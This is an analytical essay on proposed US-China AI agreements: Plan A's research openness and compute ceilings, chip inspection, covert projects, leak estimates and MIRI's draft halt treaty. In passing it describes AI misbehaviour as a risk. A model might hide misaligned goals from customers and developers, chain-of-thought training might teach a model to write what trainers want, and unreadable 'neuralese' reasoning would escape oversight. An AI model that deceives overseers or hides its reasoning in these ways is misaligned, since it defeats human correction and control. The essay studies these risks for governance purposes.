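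Plan A's figures for hidden compute do not all measure the same thing. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a median estimate that a well-run Chinese project could divert 0.5% of the world's compute. If the 98.5% refers to chips worldwide, this fits within the missing 1.5%. Alexander also applies the 98.5% to China's chips alone, in which case the two figures agree only if China owns a third of the world's compute. If it owned a tenth, 0.5% of the world's compute would be 5% of China's.

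The required accuracy also rises over time. Suppose the two governments want to rule out a secret cluster of 100,000 chips. They must account for 99% of the world's comparable chips if there are 10 million, and 99.9% if there are 100 million. Since Plan A has both countries build many more data centres, inspectors would have to keep improving to give the same assurance.

### What a covert project could do with the rest

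According to Alexander, the authors calculated that a country with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. They tested this idea by working through a case in which the Chinese Communist Party builds a secret data centre under a hydroelectric power station. They estimated how much power it would need, how it would get its smuggled chips and how quickly its models would improve.

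In a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reply on the authors' behalf estimates that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal, even if China had prepared the diversion well in advance. The reply puts the chance of such a project reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10%. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* is less confident, and gives a risk of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the work done under the deal or comes close enough to force the other side to act. Both probabilities are judgements informed by models of AI progress, and nobody can check them against past cases.

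These estimates depend heavily on how fast methods improve. Fist estimates that the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year. If better methods accounted for the whole fall and the covert project learned all of them, it would make up a thirtyfold shortage of compute in roughly two and a half years. That would only bring it to where the leading laboratories were before the deal, and superintelligence might still be far off. The same step would take ten years or more only if methods improved by no more than about 40% a year. Under Plan A, the open sites' discoveries are published, so a covert project can read them. The estimate of a decade of safety therefore assumes that the treaty holds back algorithmic progress at those sites.

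Kokotajlo argues that people who worry about covert projects should worry even more about the present race. If a project with a tiny share of the world's compute could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do so within months. This is a good reason to prefer the deal to the race, but it does not show that the deal is safe, because the open projects would be stopped at the ceiling while the covert one kept going.

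### Whether AI has an equivalent of naval tonnage

*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the American think tank R Street Institute a week before the Beijing summit and two months before Plan A, argues against any formal AI agreement with China. It welcomes talks and crisis channels but opposes binding limits, citing two earlier treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships, but Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and built without restriction, after the other powers had organised their navies around its limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

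R Street thinks that AI would invite both kinds of failure because it has no measurable equivalent of naval tonnage. R Street argues that the number of weights in a model is a poor guide to its abilities, and that a research programme that breaks an agreement looks the same as one that keeps it.

Chips are the obvious thing for a treaty to count, since few factories can make them and a large number of them needs a large building and a great deal of power. R Street is therefore wrong on the narrow point that AI offers nothing to count. The number of chips is not an exact measure of AI capability, but tonnage was not an exact measure of a navy's strength either, since a well-designed ship could beat a heavier one. Coe and Vaynman still consider the limits on warships between the wars a success.

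Counting chips helps less with the secret cheating that R Street fears. The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons programme because weapons laboratories are small and look like civilian ones. With present methods, an AI project that could compete with the leaders would be much easier to find, and Plan A's inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing tens of thousands of missing chips. But the chips at a declared site can serve either a permitted run or a forbidden one, and Plan A relies on monitoring equipment and public records to tell the two apart. If the equipment did not work, R Street's point about indistinguishable research programmes would stand, however accurate the chip count.

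Plan A separately addresses the danger that one side leaves openly, as Japan did. A country that left would lose the data centres it had built since the deal began, so its rivals would not face a sudden burst of construction with only the capacity the treaty allowed. This protection depends on a credible threat to destroy the chips.

Chip counts help least with Plan A's capability ceiling, because two models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in ability. American and Chinese officials would also need to test models and agree on which tests count. The conflicting estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged behind American models suggest how hard that could be. Under Plan A, officials on both sides would at least have the same records and could run each other's tests, but they could still disagree over whether a model was too dangerous to train further.

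Better methods also make a chip count a less reliable limit than warship tonnage was, because the same number of chips can do more every year as researchers find ways to train with less. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement thinks that open research will probably produce an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. Plan A treats such a leap as unlikely and proposes that the two governments discourage research that could lead to one. It acknowledges that a new approach to building AI would reach any covert project as soon as a research site published it.

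## Plan A: why its authors expect shared research and slower progress

Publishing nearly all AI research would supply any covert project with new methods. Plan A accepts this because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than covert projects. Officials would have to decide which training methods to allow and when to raise the capability ceiling, and Plan A argues that they would decide better if everyone could examine the evidence. It also aims to stop companies and governments from abusing their control over AI, for example by secretly training models to be loyal to them.

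Plan A argues that openness should speed up research, because scientists would repeat less of each other's work, more of them could study the newest models, and outsiders could find mistakes in safety cases. The agreement should still slow capabilities, mainly because the two governments would cap them. The group also expects companies to invest less in algorithms that rivals would see at once, and it wants regulators to make progress depend more on compute, which inspectors can count.

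### What outside scientists would gain

In the earlier invented example, two equal programmes learned 36% more by sharing everything, and they would learn more still if they stopped duplicating each other's work. Plan A would also give outside researchers the same access to the newest models as staff at the leading companies. In 2026 only a small fraction of the researchers with the right expertise can do alignment experiments on those models. The others work at universities, non-profit organisations or companies that are behind.

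In a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR describes assessing AI companies without such access. METR prepared a report on the risk of companies losing control of their models, with the participation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to plan the report's argument before it saw the evidence, and every question it asked needed an obvious connection to that argument. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in a form that humans cannot read, but it could not ask for a detailed description of how the company trained them.

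Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies decided what METR had to keep confidential. For months only a small team could discuss the material. When the team could talk to other experts, new considerations came up. In a related exercise, one METR employee spent three weeks testing a company's safeguards from the inside and could not tell his manager how it was going.

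Cotra expects openness to speed up this kind of work dramatically and to make rules easier to enforce. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Several companies intend not to put "too much training pressure" on it, because that pressure might teach a model to write what its trainers like to read. A company can easily stretch such a vague promise, and more than one has admitted to training on the chain of thought by accident. If researchers at rival companies could see the training, they could object at once, and regulators would not have to define every borderline case in advance.

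Cotra's account is good evidence that restricted access slows outside evaluators, though it comes from a single organisation and she does not estimate how much time openness would save. She also concedes that total research transparency is very hard to get, because the US government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She therefore expects a more limited system of outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop.

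Plan A acknowledges that openness could also discourage some safety research, because a company that has to publish everything may avoid tests that could make its models look bad. This problem seems manageable, since regulators could require the most important tests and outsiders could run others.

### Whether openness helps safety more than capabilities

The same access is just as useful to people who want more capable models. A scientist with a half-trained model and rented compute can study how the model deceives users or how to improve its mathematics. Companies have the most reason to keep their training methods secret, so publishing everything would probably reveal more about capabilities than about safety. In a reply to comments on the AI Futures Project announcement, one of Plan A's authors accepts that alignment research will probably produce some better algorithms as a side effect.

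Disclosure also weakens each company's incentive to fund safety research, since it would rather let a competitor pay for a safeguard that everyone can copy. Any advantage that openness gives safety under Plan A therefore depends on the agreement's other rules. A company that needs an accepted safety case before its next training run has a commercial reason to do safety research, even if others will read the results. It has less reason to look for abilities it could not use under the ceiling.

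### Why companies might stop looking for better algorithms

An AI company's main advantage over its competitors is knowing better methods than they do. Plan A would remove this advantage, and it predicts that companies would invest less in algorithms as a result. The example it gives is research into models whose reasoning humans cannot read.

A model that reasons in words can pass on only a little information with each word. It might reason better if it passed long lists of numbers, which researchers call "neuralese", from one step to the next. But then nobody could check its reasoning by reading it. Many researchers would regret losing this safeguard, yet each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a competitor develops it first.

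The table gives an example with invented numbers. The research costs a company 2. A company that has neuralese to itself gains 5 by taking customers from its competitors, and a company without it loses 4. If both have it, neither gains customers from the other.

| Payoffs to companies A and B (invented numbers) | Results stay secret | Both see results at once | Both see results at once, and a bigger market is worth 3 to each |
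|---|---|---|---|
| Neither does the research | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| Only A does it | A +3, B −4 | A −2, B 0 | A +1, B +3 |
| Both do it | A −2, B −2 | A −2, B −2 | A +1, B +1 |

If results stay secret, each company does better by doing the research, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had started. If both see the results at once, the company that pays for the research gets nothing for its money. Each company can also safely wait, because it would notice if the other made a serious attempt.

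Plan A makes a good argument for openness over confidential audits. If only government auditors saw the research, a company could still hope to keep neuralese to itself. Once it had started work, it would also have a reason to persuade the auditors that the method was less dangerous than it sounded.

The argument is weaker as a reason to think companies would stop doing research. In the last column, better models attract new customers to the whole industry. Each company would prefer its competitor to pay for the research, but would rather pay for it than have nobody do it. This might delay the research without preventing it. The effect would be strongest in an industry with many small companies. A company with half the market gets back much more of what it spends on a shared improvement than one with a twentieth, and a company with many chips benefits whenever a new method lets each chip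 do more.

A commenter on the announcement argues that Plan A also neglects the advantage of being first, because competitors need time to train a model with a new method even if they understand it immediately. Under Plan A, though, competitors could follow the experiments as they happened and start training at almost the same time as the company that ran them. The researchers who developed the method would still know best how to use it, so their company would keep some advantage, but a smaller one than today.

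Another commenter, who compares published algorithms to public goods, expects companies to switch to research that is hard to copy because it only pays off with their own data or hardware. The author who replied called lower investment in algorithms "a feature, not a bug", but did not address this switch. Companies could still compete over the training data and settings that Plan A keeps in its opaque database. A third commenter expects good data to become the main bottleneck between 2028 and 2030. If so, the incentive argument would not apply to a large part of progress.

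All four companies in METR's exercise said that they did not use architectures that reason in neuralese. So they avoided these architectures even though there was no total research transparency, but it is unclear from their statements whether they did so for safety or because the method does not work well enough yet.

### From better algorithms to more chips

Plan A's regulators would try to get most of the improvement in AI from larger training runs and to hold back new methods, especially new approaches to building AI. Governments can count chips and destroy them if the deal collapses, but researchers would still know any algorithms they had learned.

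Plan A would also treat methods differently according to how easily they spread. Anyone can copy a new model architecture or a better optimisation algorithm (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training). Large collections of training tasks, software designed for particular hardware and methods that need a great deal of compute are harder to use elsewhere. Plan A proposes that companies work on the second kind where possible.

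A covert project falls much further behind when the open sites' progress comes from chips rather than methods. Suppose that the best open sites become eight times more effective every year, counting both chips and methods, and so improve 512-fold in three years. A covert project has a fixed number of chips but reads every publication. If the open sites' chips double each year and their methods become four times as efficient, the covert project becomes 64 times more effective over the three years. If their chips quadruple each year and their methods only double in efficiency, it becomes eight times more effective. Shifting progress from methods to chips does not slow the frontier unless regulators also limit total progress.

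Algorithms may be hard to restrict in practice. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about making its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become more capable. The American regulator, with 200 staff, is busy with complaints about bias and environmental harm. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique. The commenter doubts that regulating algorithms could slow progress by more than a factor of two and would rather control chips and the machines that make them.

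The factor of two is a guess, but the story is right that regulators can see published research and still be too slow to understand it. Plan A expects outside experts and AI assistants to do much of the reading, but officials would still have to agree on what to ban while the technique was spreading.

Relying on chips also gives the two countries more of them to race with if the deal breaks down. The researcher Tom Davidson compared this stock of chips to "dry tinder". The safety of the shift to compute therefore depends on how credible the threat to destroy the new data centres is.

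### Why governments would still want more capable AI

Sharing methods reduces the advantage that one country can gain over the other, but both would still benefit from better AI, which could cure diseases, raise incomes and strengthen their armed forces against other countries. In Plan A's scenario, the American economy grows by about 85% in a year by 2032 or 2033, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of the 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo. Countries then limit growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and trading permits for it. The need for this limit suggests that openness does not remove the desire for faster growth.

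Each government could also gain power over the other by secretly developing a model above the ceiling. A participant in the discussion of the announcement argued that fear of AI would not remove this temptation, because frightened governments would agree on a lower ceiling but each would still gain by cheating on it. Someone else replied that countries sometimes keep their promises even when they would gain by breaking them. Both may be right, but a prudent government would require more verification than it would need if it could count on the other to keep its promise.

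The scenario includes one dispute of this kind, set in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning while it works for customers. Because the research is public, experts worldwide notice. Safety cases rely on studying a model before its release, but a model that keeps learning could acquire new abilities afterwards. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators see no need. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban, on condition that the United States accepts the same one.

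In this scenario, transparency reveals the problem but does not resolve it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project plan, objects that the agreement has no procedure for deciding what to prohibit. Governments might refuse to let a rival hold the power to destroy their data centres if the only earlier steps were arguments and threats. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better idea, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present race. That may well be true, but the pace of AI development would still depend on the outcome of each negotiation. If both governments wanted the economic benefits of continual learning, they could allow it despite seeing all the evidence of its dangers.

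### What openness and secrecy did to earlier inventions

Two studies of American patents offer some evidence on how access to knowledge affects research. In 1956 the Bell System, the country's dominant telephone company, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents free of charge. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared these 7,820 patents with others from the same year and field that inventors had previously cited equally often. After the settlement, other companies cited Bell's patents about 17% more than the comparison suggested they would have without it, and young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

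The increase in inventions occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell still controlled the market for telephone equipment, so other companies had little to gain from inventing for it. Free methods would likewise do little for an AI developer without compute or customers. Plan A would rent out compute and allow many companies to compete, so AI would be more like the fields where the settlement led to more inventions.

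Bell continued to patent at about the same rate, but this is weak evidence of whether AI companies would do so under Plan A. The settlement freed only existing patents and let Bell charge reasonable fees for new ones, whereas Plan A would also give away future discoveries. Bell's patents were also already public, so the settlement let others use the inventions but did not reveal any secrets.

Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the opposite policy, secrecy. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders for more than 11,000 patent applications in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Inventors could not disclose these inventions or apply for patents abroad. The government lifted most of the orders when the war ended. Gross compared the affected inventions and companies with similar ones that were less affected.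 He found that secrecy made the inventions harder to sell, and reduced and delayed later inventions based on them. Companies with many secrecy orders moved their research into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960.

Both studies suggest that research advances faster when researchers can see and use each other's knowledge. Gross also partly supports Plan A's incentive argument, because companies turned away from work they could not exploit. But they turned to other inventions instead of inventing less overall, and AI companies might do the same by moving from published algorithms to private data.

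Neither study can show what happens when governments limit the final product. Companies that used Bell's patents were free to make their devices as good as they could, and the wartime government wanted better radar as soon as possible. Patents and citations are also a better measure of how widely inventors use an idea than of how far the best technology advances. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that openness helps ideas spread than that it speeds up progress at the frontier.

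### Critics who oppose any slowdown

Some critics think the danger is too uncertain to justify slowing AI progress. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reproduces an exchange in which Maxwell Tabarrok asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Anthropic's Mythos safe. He expects alignment to keep improving along with capabilities, because customers want products they can control. Thomas Larsen, one of Plan A's authors, replies that the plan recommends moving quickly to the level of top human experts and pausing only then. Researchers would thus have better and better models to study, which answers Tabarrok's objection about 2023.

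Larsen's reply does not deal with the argument about customers. Kokotajlo gives a better answer in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise. Customers can reward a company only for fixing faults they can see. A clever model with the wrong goals might hide those goals until it no longer needed to, so neither customers nor the company would notice the fault in time.

Ramez Naam supports outside audits but regards Plan A's restrictions as authoritarian. He also thinks that AI research has steeply diminishing returns, which would make a runaway acceleration unlikely. If he is right, the ceiling would do considerable harm and prevent little. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks this disagreement about future capabilities underlies most of the others. He suggests that both camps agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment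 above 25%. Those who expect no such events would lose nothing by agreeing. The agreement would be hard to enforce, since companies and governments have ignored earlier warning signs.

The plan also raises a privacy problem, because governments would monitor the data centres on which most of the economy would depend. According to the critique of the AI Futures Project proposal, compute equal to only 100,000 H100 chips worldwide could serve customers with a guarantee that nobody keeps a record, while up to 100 billion could run without that guarantee. An author replied that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share. This is a substantial concession, but it would have little effect on the pace of progress, since the privacy of customers' conversations is unrelated to publishing research.

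Semafor compared the politics of Plan A to a fairy tale, but noted that the plan would allow unprecedented economic growth. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers". Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who does not agree with everything in the plan, praised its push for more openness and wider access. Critics of the slowdown can therefore support those parts of Plan A, and if they got only those parts, AI might well advance faster than it does now.

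### Critics who fear leaks

Other critics think that Plan A slows AI too little because it lets researchers publish. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement says that restricting the sharing of new knowledge is the strongest available way to slow AI. The commenter notes that Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their models, and cites American secrecy about military radar as proof that restrictions can work. Gross's findings support the claim that secrecy slows follow-on research. But radar still advanced rapidly during the war, because the government paid for it and researchers with permission could work together.

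Kokotajlo's group sees some benefit in such restrictions but expects them to make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases. Another participant argued that, under the commenter's proposal, American and Chinese officials would still watch each other's laboratories. If a laboratory found a way to build superintelligence with few chips, both governments would know, and each could use the method in secret. Keeping it from the public would prevent thousands of others from using it, but the two governments most able to use it would still be tempted to.

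How much leaks matter depends largely on what a covert project could do with them. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about this and remain substantially uncertain. The choice of openness therefore depends on comparing two dangers, covert projects and poor regulation, that no one can measure well.

The United States would also lose its lead in methods. When a commenter on the announcement asked whether the pause would use up that lead, one of the authors said no, because by 2040 the two countries would be very confident that no covert project existed. The commenter replied that if nobody could gain a new lead and the deal collapsed, dozens of the open laboratories might be able to build superintelligence. In the interview, Kokotajlo treats the spread of AI to other companies and countries as a goal, because it prevents a few people from controlling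 the most powerful systems. But the plan for a collapse restores only the old balance of chips, so the United States would return to the race without its lead in methods, and China would have less reason to fear losing.

The critique of the AI Futures Project plan expresses doubt that China would want the deal, even though China would gain from it. China leads in many industries and may think it can keep up in AI without such an intrusive agreement. The AI Futures Project replies that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

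### How much of the slowdown comes from openness

The dates in the AI Futures Project's scenario are assumptions, but they suggest that the plan relies mostly on the ceiling to delay superintelligence. The deal delays it by ten years. About five of those years are the pause that begins in the mid-2030s, and another half-year is the halt in 2029, before the two governments open their research to each other. Weaker incentives to find new algorithms could account for much of the delay only in the remaining four or five years, when the rising ceiling also slows progress.

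Openness without a ceiling could easily make AI advance faster. In the invented example above, two equal programmes would have to cut their research effort by more than 26% to cancel out the effect of sharing. Companies would cut research somewhat if new algorithms no longer gave them a private advantage. But those with large market shares, many chips or private data would keep investing, and the Bell settlement suggests that smaller companies would build on the larger ones' published work.

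A ceiling would slow the frontier even without open research, if each side could check that the other respected it. Openness contributes to the slowdown mostly indirectly, by adding observers and by giving companies less reason to develop a dangerous method and then argue for permission to use it. An agreement could therefore give up much of its openness and still keep most of the delay, provided that inspectors could see enough to enforce the ceiling.

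## Agreements that disclose less: filtered reports, sealed sites and a halt

The AI Futures Project has also considered agreements with less openness than Plan A. It sets three requirements for any such agreement while development continues: each government must be able to see how the other country's developers use their chips, model weights must be safe from theft by foreign states, and the public must be able to use the newest models. Filtered transparency and algorithmic security would both let companies keep training new models while hiding most of their methods from the public. A halt would stop large-scale research, leaving few new methods to hide.

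| | Full openness | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the research | Nearly everyone | Researchers on site and auditors from both countries | The same people, who may not leave | No large-scale research to see |
| What leaves the site | Nearly all methods, and finished weights for customers' use | Approved reports, the staff themselves, and finished weights | Finished weights only | Nothing new |
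| Does training of frontier models continue? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can challenge a safety case | Anyone | People on site, and outsiders as far as the reports allow | People on site | No new safety cases |

### Filtered transparency

Under filtered transparency, companies do nearly all their AI research at guarded sites where the chips are kept and the researchers work. American and Chinese auditors work there with enough access to check that the agreement is being followed and judge whether the research is safe. They report on what the models can do and how safe the models' designs are, and both governments must approve each report before it leaves the site. Finished weights go to the data centres that serve customers.

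The two governments can decide how much to cut from the reports. With few cuts, the design is close to full openness. Heavier cuts hide more methods and make it harder for a thief to smuggle out pieces of a model disguised as ordinary text.

However, researchers travel in and out, and the AI Futures Project thinks they would almost certainly tell their governments about most of the algorithms. Filtering would therefore hide methods from researchers in other countries much better than from the US and Chinese governments. American methods would still reach China, and a covert project run by either government could use them.

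Outsiders could challenge a safety case only on the evidence in the approved reports. The fairly small group on site would have to find every other mistaken assumption itself, much as METR's team had to work for months without consulting other experts. The AI Futures Project also worries that if American companies all trained the same political bias into their models, American auditors might be too busy to notice or might share it, and Chinese auditors might not care.

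The governments could reduce this problem by showing the full evidence to selected academics and rival companies. A rival has good reason to report a competitor's reckless experiment, but less reason to support a rule that would restrict every company. The governments would also still choose which academics to ask.

### Algorithmic security

Algorithmic security adds a much stricter rule that researchers and auditors must stay inside the site and may not send information out, so only finished weights leave.

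The rule has to be this strict because people can remember methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, explains that a model's weights form a single digital object, whereas knowledge of methods is spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. The report identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and defines five levels of protection, matched to increasingly capable attackers.

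Sealing a site also makes it harder to oversee. Neither government would receive enough information to judge a safety case, so each would have to rely on its own auditors inside the site to judge it. The auditors would at least need a way to signal that someone had broken the rules. Inspecting a site this way would come close to the kind of inspection that makes a deal possible in Coe and Vaynman's model, because it would reveal little except whether the other side was complying.

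A simple signal works well for a clear rule, such as a cap on compute, but badly if the auditors have to decide whether a new type of model is safe enough to train further. A government that doubted their decision would have no evidence to examine. The public could test the finished models and might find faults, but could not trace them to their causes in training.

Staffing might be difficult too, because many leading researchers would refuse to live under these conditions. Anyone who left after three years would take everything they had learned with them. The site could ease this problem by holding people only until their newest knowledge was out of date, but this would delay leaks rather than prevent them.

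### How much would leak

The AI Futures Project guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. The group calls these forecasts very rough. Its members are not security experts and would like specialists to make their own estimates, including of how long the leaks would take.

The figures depend on how much progress comes from ideas that others can easily reuse, such as a better architecture, and how much comes from large datasets. Some of these data are in Plan A's opaque database, which helps explain why even full openness does not leak everything. Filtering removes ideas from the reports but not from the researchers' memories, so it prevents less than a third of the leaks that full openness would allow. Sealing the sites also stops the researchers from leaving. The 14% that still leaks presumably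 allows for security failures.

A covert project benefits from the total amount that leaks, which depends partly on how much progress is made. If sealed sites make 100 units of progress, 14 units leak. Open sites leak 67% of their progress, so they leak the same amount if they make only about 21 units. Full openness therefore leaks no more than sealing if it holds algorithmic progress to about 21% of the sealed rate (14/67), and no more than filtering if it holds progress to about 70% of the filtered rate (47/67).

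The table shows how this could affect the covert project discussed earlier, which has a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The calculation assumes that methods at the sites would otherwise become three times as efficient every year, close to the historical rate. A threefold gain is about 1.6 doublings, and the calculation applies the leaked share to these doublings. It also assumes that leaks are immediate and that the covert project discovers nothing itself.

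| Design | Yearly improvement at the sites | Yearly improvement from leaks | Years until leaks make up for the missing compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full openness | 3-fold | 2.1-fold | 4.6 |
| Filtered transparency | 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 6.6 |
| Algorithmic security | 3-fold | 1.17-fold | 22 |
| Full openness at 21% of the sealed rate | 1.26-fold | 1.17-fold | 22 |

To match sealing, open sites would thus have to limit the improvement in their methods to about 26% a year while sealed sites kept tripling their efficiency, which is a demanding condition. The governments could also apply a capability ceiling and limits on new algorithms at sealed sites. If those rules worked equally well at open and sealed sites, full openness would leak almost five times as much as sealing.

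Openness itself would have to make up the difference. Companies might look for fewer new methods if competitors could see them immediately, but this alone seems unlikely to reduce progress by four-fifths. Outside experts could also help regulators notice forbidden research. Still, in *our response to seb krier on plan a*, one of the plan's authors concedes that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to set up as market schemes than the plan's other limits, some of which rely on tradable permits.

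The condition is easier to meet if sealing works less well than the group expects. If sealed sites leaked 30% of their progress, open sites would need to hold their progress to 45% of the sealed rate. The comparison with filtering would also be much more favourable to openness. A government that doubts it can keep researchers confined for years has less reason to give up public scrutiny.

### MIRI's draft of a halt

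Governments could enforce a complete halt to large-scale AI research by declaring and inspecting chips, as they do in the first months of Plan A. The AI Futures Project calls a longer halt "Plan S" and compares it to a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a draft treaty with 15 articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries and form its first Executive Council, where each could veto any decision. A technical body would do the daily work. Because people could still use existing AI models and developers could train smaller ones, the treaty would need more monitoring than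 a complete halt.

The draft forbids training that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Developers need the coalition's approval for training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and need no permission below that. For existing models, the draft forbids further training above 10^23 operations.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Plan A's capability ceiling would also require American and Chinese officials to agree on tests, a difficulty that a limit on operations avoids.

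Before a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer must show the technical body all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. The inspectors may not take away data or storage devices, but the technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause. It must pass everything it receives to both governments.

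The two governments would see much about the methods used in these runs. Little of it should be new, though, because developers may use only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. The training data could be more sensitive, and Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak secrets.

### How inspectors would check the chips

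Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The clusters would have to be in declared buildings that inspectors can enter. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

Inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips, because chips exchange far more data during training than when answering customers' requests. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

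The draft is weaker where one country suspects the other of hiding a site. Inspectors must be let in within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these a year. But the council decides by consensus and at first has only two members, so either government could block an inspection on its own territory. Its rival would then have to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers, or treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as the United States did when Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in Iraq.

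Under the draft, if a country tried to build superintelligence, others could impose sanctions, then carry out cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on its AI hardware. A country leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

### Why the draft restricts research

A limit on training compute becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a similar factor, about 3.5, by combining a theoretical model with data on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families.

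At the threefold rate, the operations required fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. A model that now takes 10^24 operations to train, the upper limit, could then be trained with 10^22, in a run that nobody would have to report. Sixteen H100s could finish that run in about a week. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate.

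The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient or more capable general-purpose models, training across many scattered sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would divide such research into "controlled" work, which it could review, and "prohibited" work. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or help anyone else do it. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

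MIRI's design has the clearest effects on shared research and progress of all the designs here. It would stop new methods from spreading and, as far as possible, stop anyone from finding them. American and Chinese officials would learn about controlled research, but the public would learn less about frontier AI methods than it does now.

Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. The act makes information about making nuclear weapons secret from the start, even if a private citizen produces it. It remains unclear whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI algorithms would probably face the same challenge, and would affect many more people.

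American and Chinese officials could enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are crucial. Watching a group of that size seems possible, and a large secret project would need many of the same people. But according to the draft's commentary, a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

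### From yearly disclosures to a binding agreement

Scher and colleagues know that governments will not sign this treaty soon. In an appendix, they describe six stages that could lead to the treaty and beyond it, which they present as a hypothetical path, not as a recommendation.

| Stage | What governments do | What the United States and China show each other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declare principles, including no first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Some information on AI risks, chips and research |
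| 2 | Open secure channels between senior officials and make voluntary safety commitments | Yearly confidential disclosures, and notice of large training runs and releases |
| 3 | Negotiate binding limits | Enough to test methods of monitoring chips |
| 4 | Put the full agreement into force | Chip registers, code and data for medium-sized runs, and controlled research |
| 5 | Work on alignment and on social problems such as unemployment | As in stage 4 |
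| 6 | Introduce superintelligence once it is safe | Not specified |

In the second stage, each government would confidentially describe its most consequential AI systems once a year, including their purpose, capabilities and hardware. It would also report the location and size of its data centres, but would not disclose weights or algorithms. Both governments would give advance notice of training runs and releases above an agreed size.

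This is almost entirely status information, so it would do little to spread methods. It would not directly slow progress in either country, because the second stage contains no binding limits. That stage also has no inspections, so a government could leave out its most secret project. But early declarations could help later verification. If inspectors in the fourth stage found an old, undeclared data centre, they would know the earlier declarations had been false.

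The official dialogue has reached parts of the first two stages, with the 2024 agreement on nuclear decisions and the planned incident channel. Neither government has publicly agreed to yearly disclosures or notice of training runs. These measures would be a natural next step for officials who want more transparency without sharing methods.

### Bad regulation or leaked methods

The AI Futures Project and MIRI agree that the present race is too dangerous and that the United States and China have to lead any solution. Kokotajlo and Larsen of the AI Futures Project commented on drafts of MIRI's proposal, although that does not mean they endorse it. The AI Futures Project recommends full openness because it fears bad regulation more than leaks, while MIRI wants to prevent dangerous methods from being discovered or spread.

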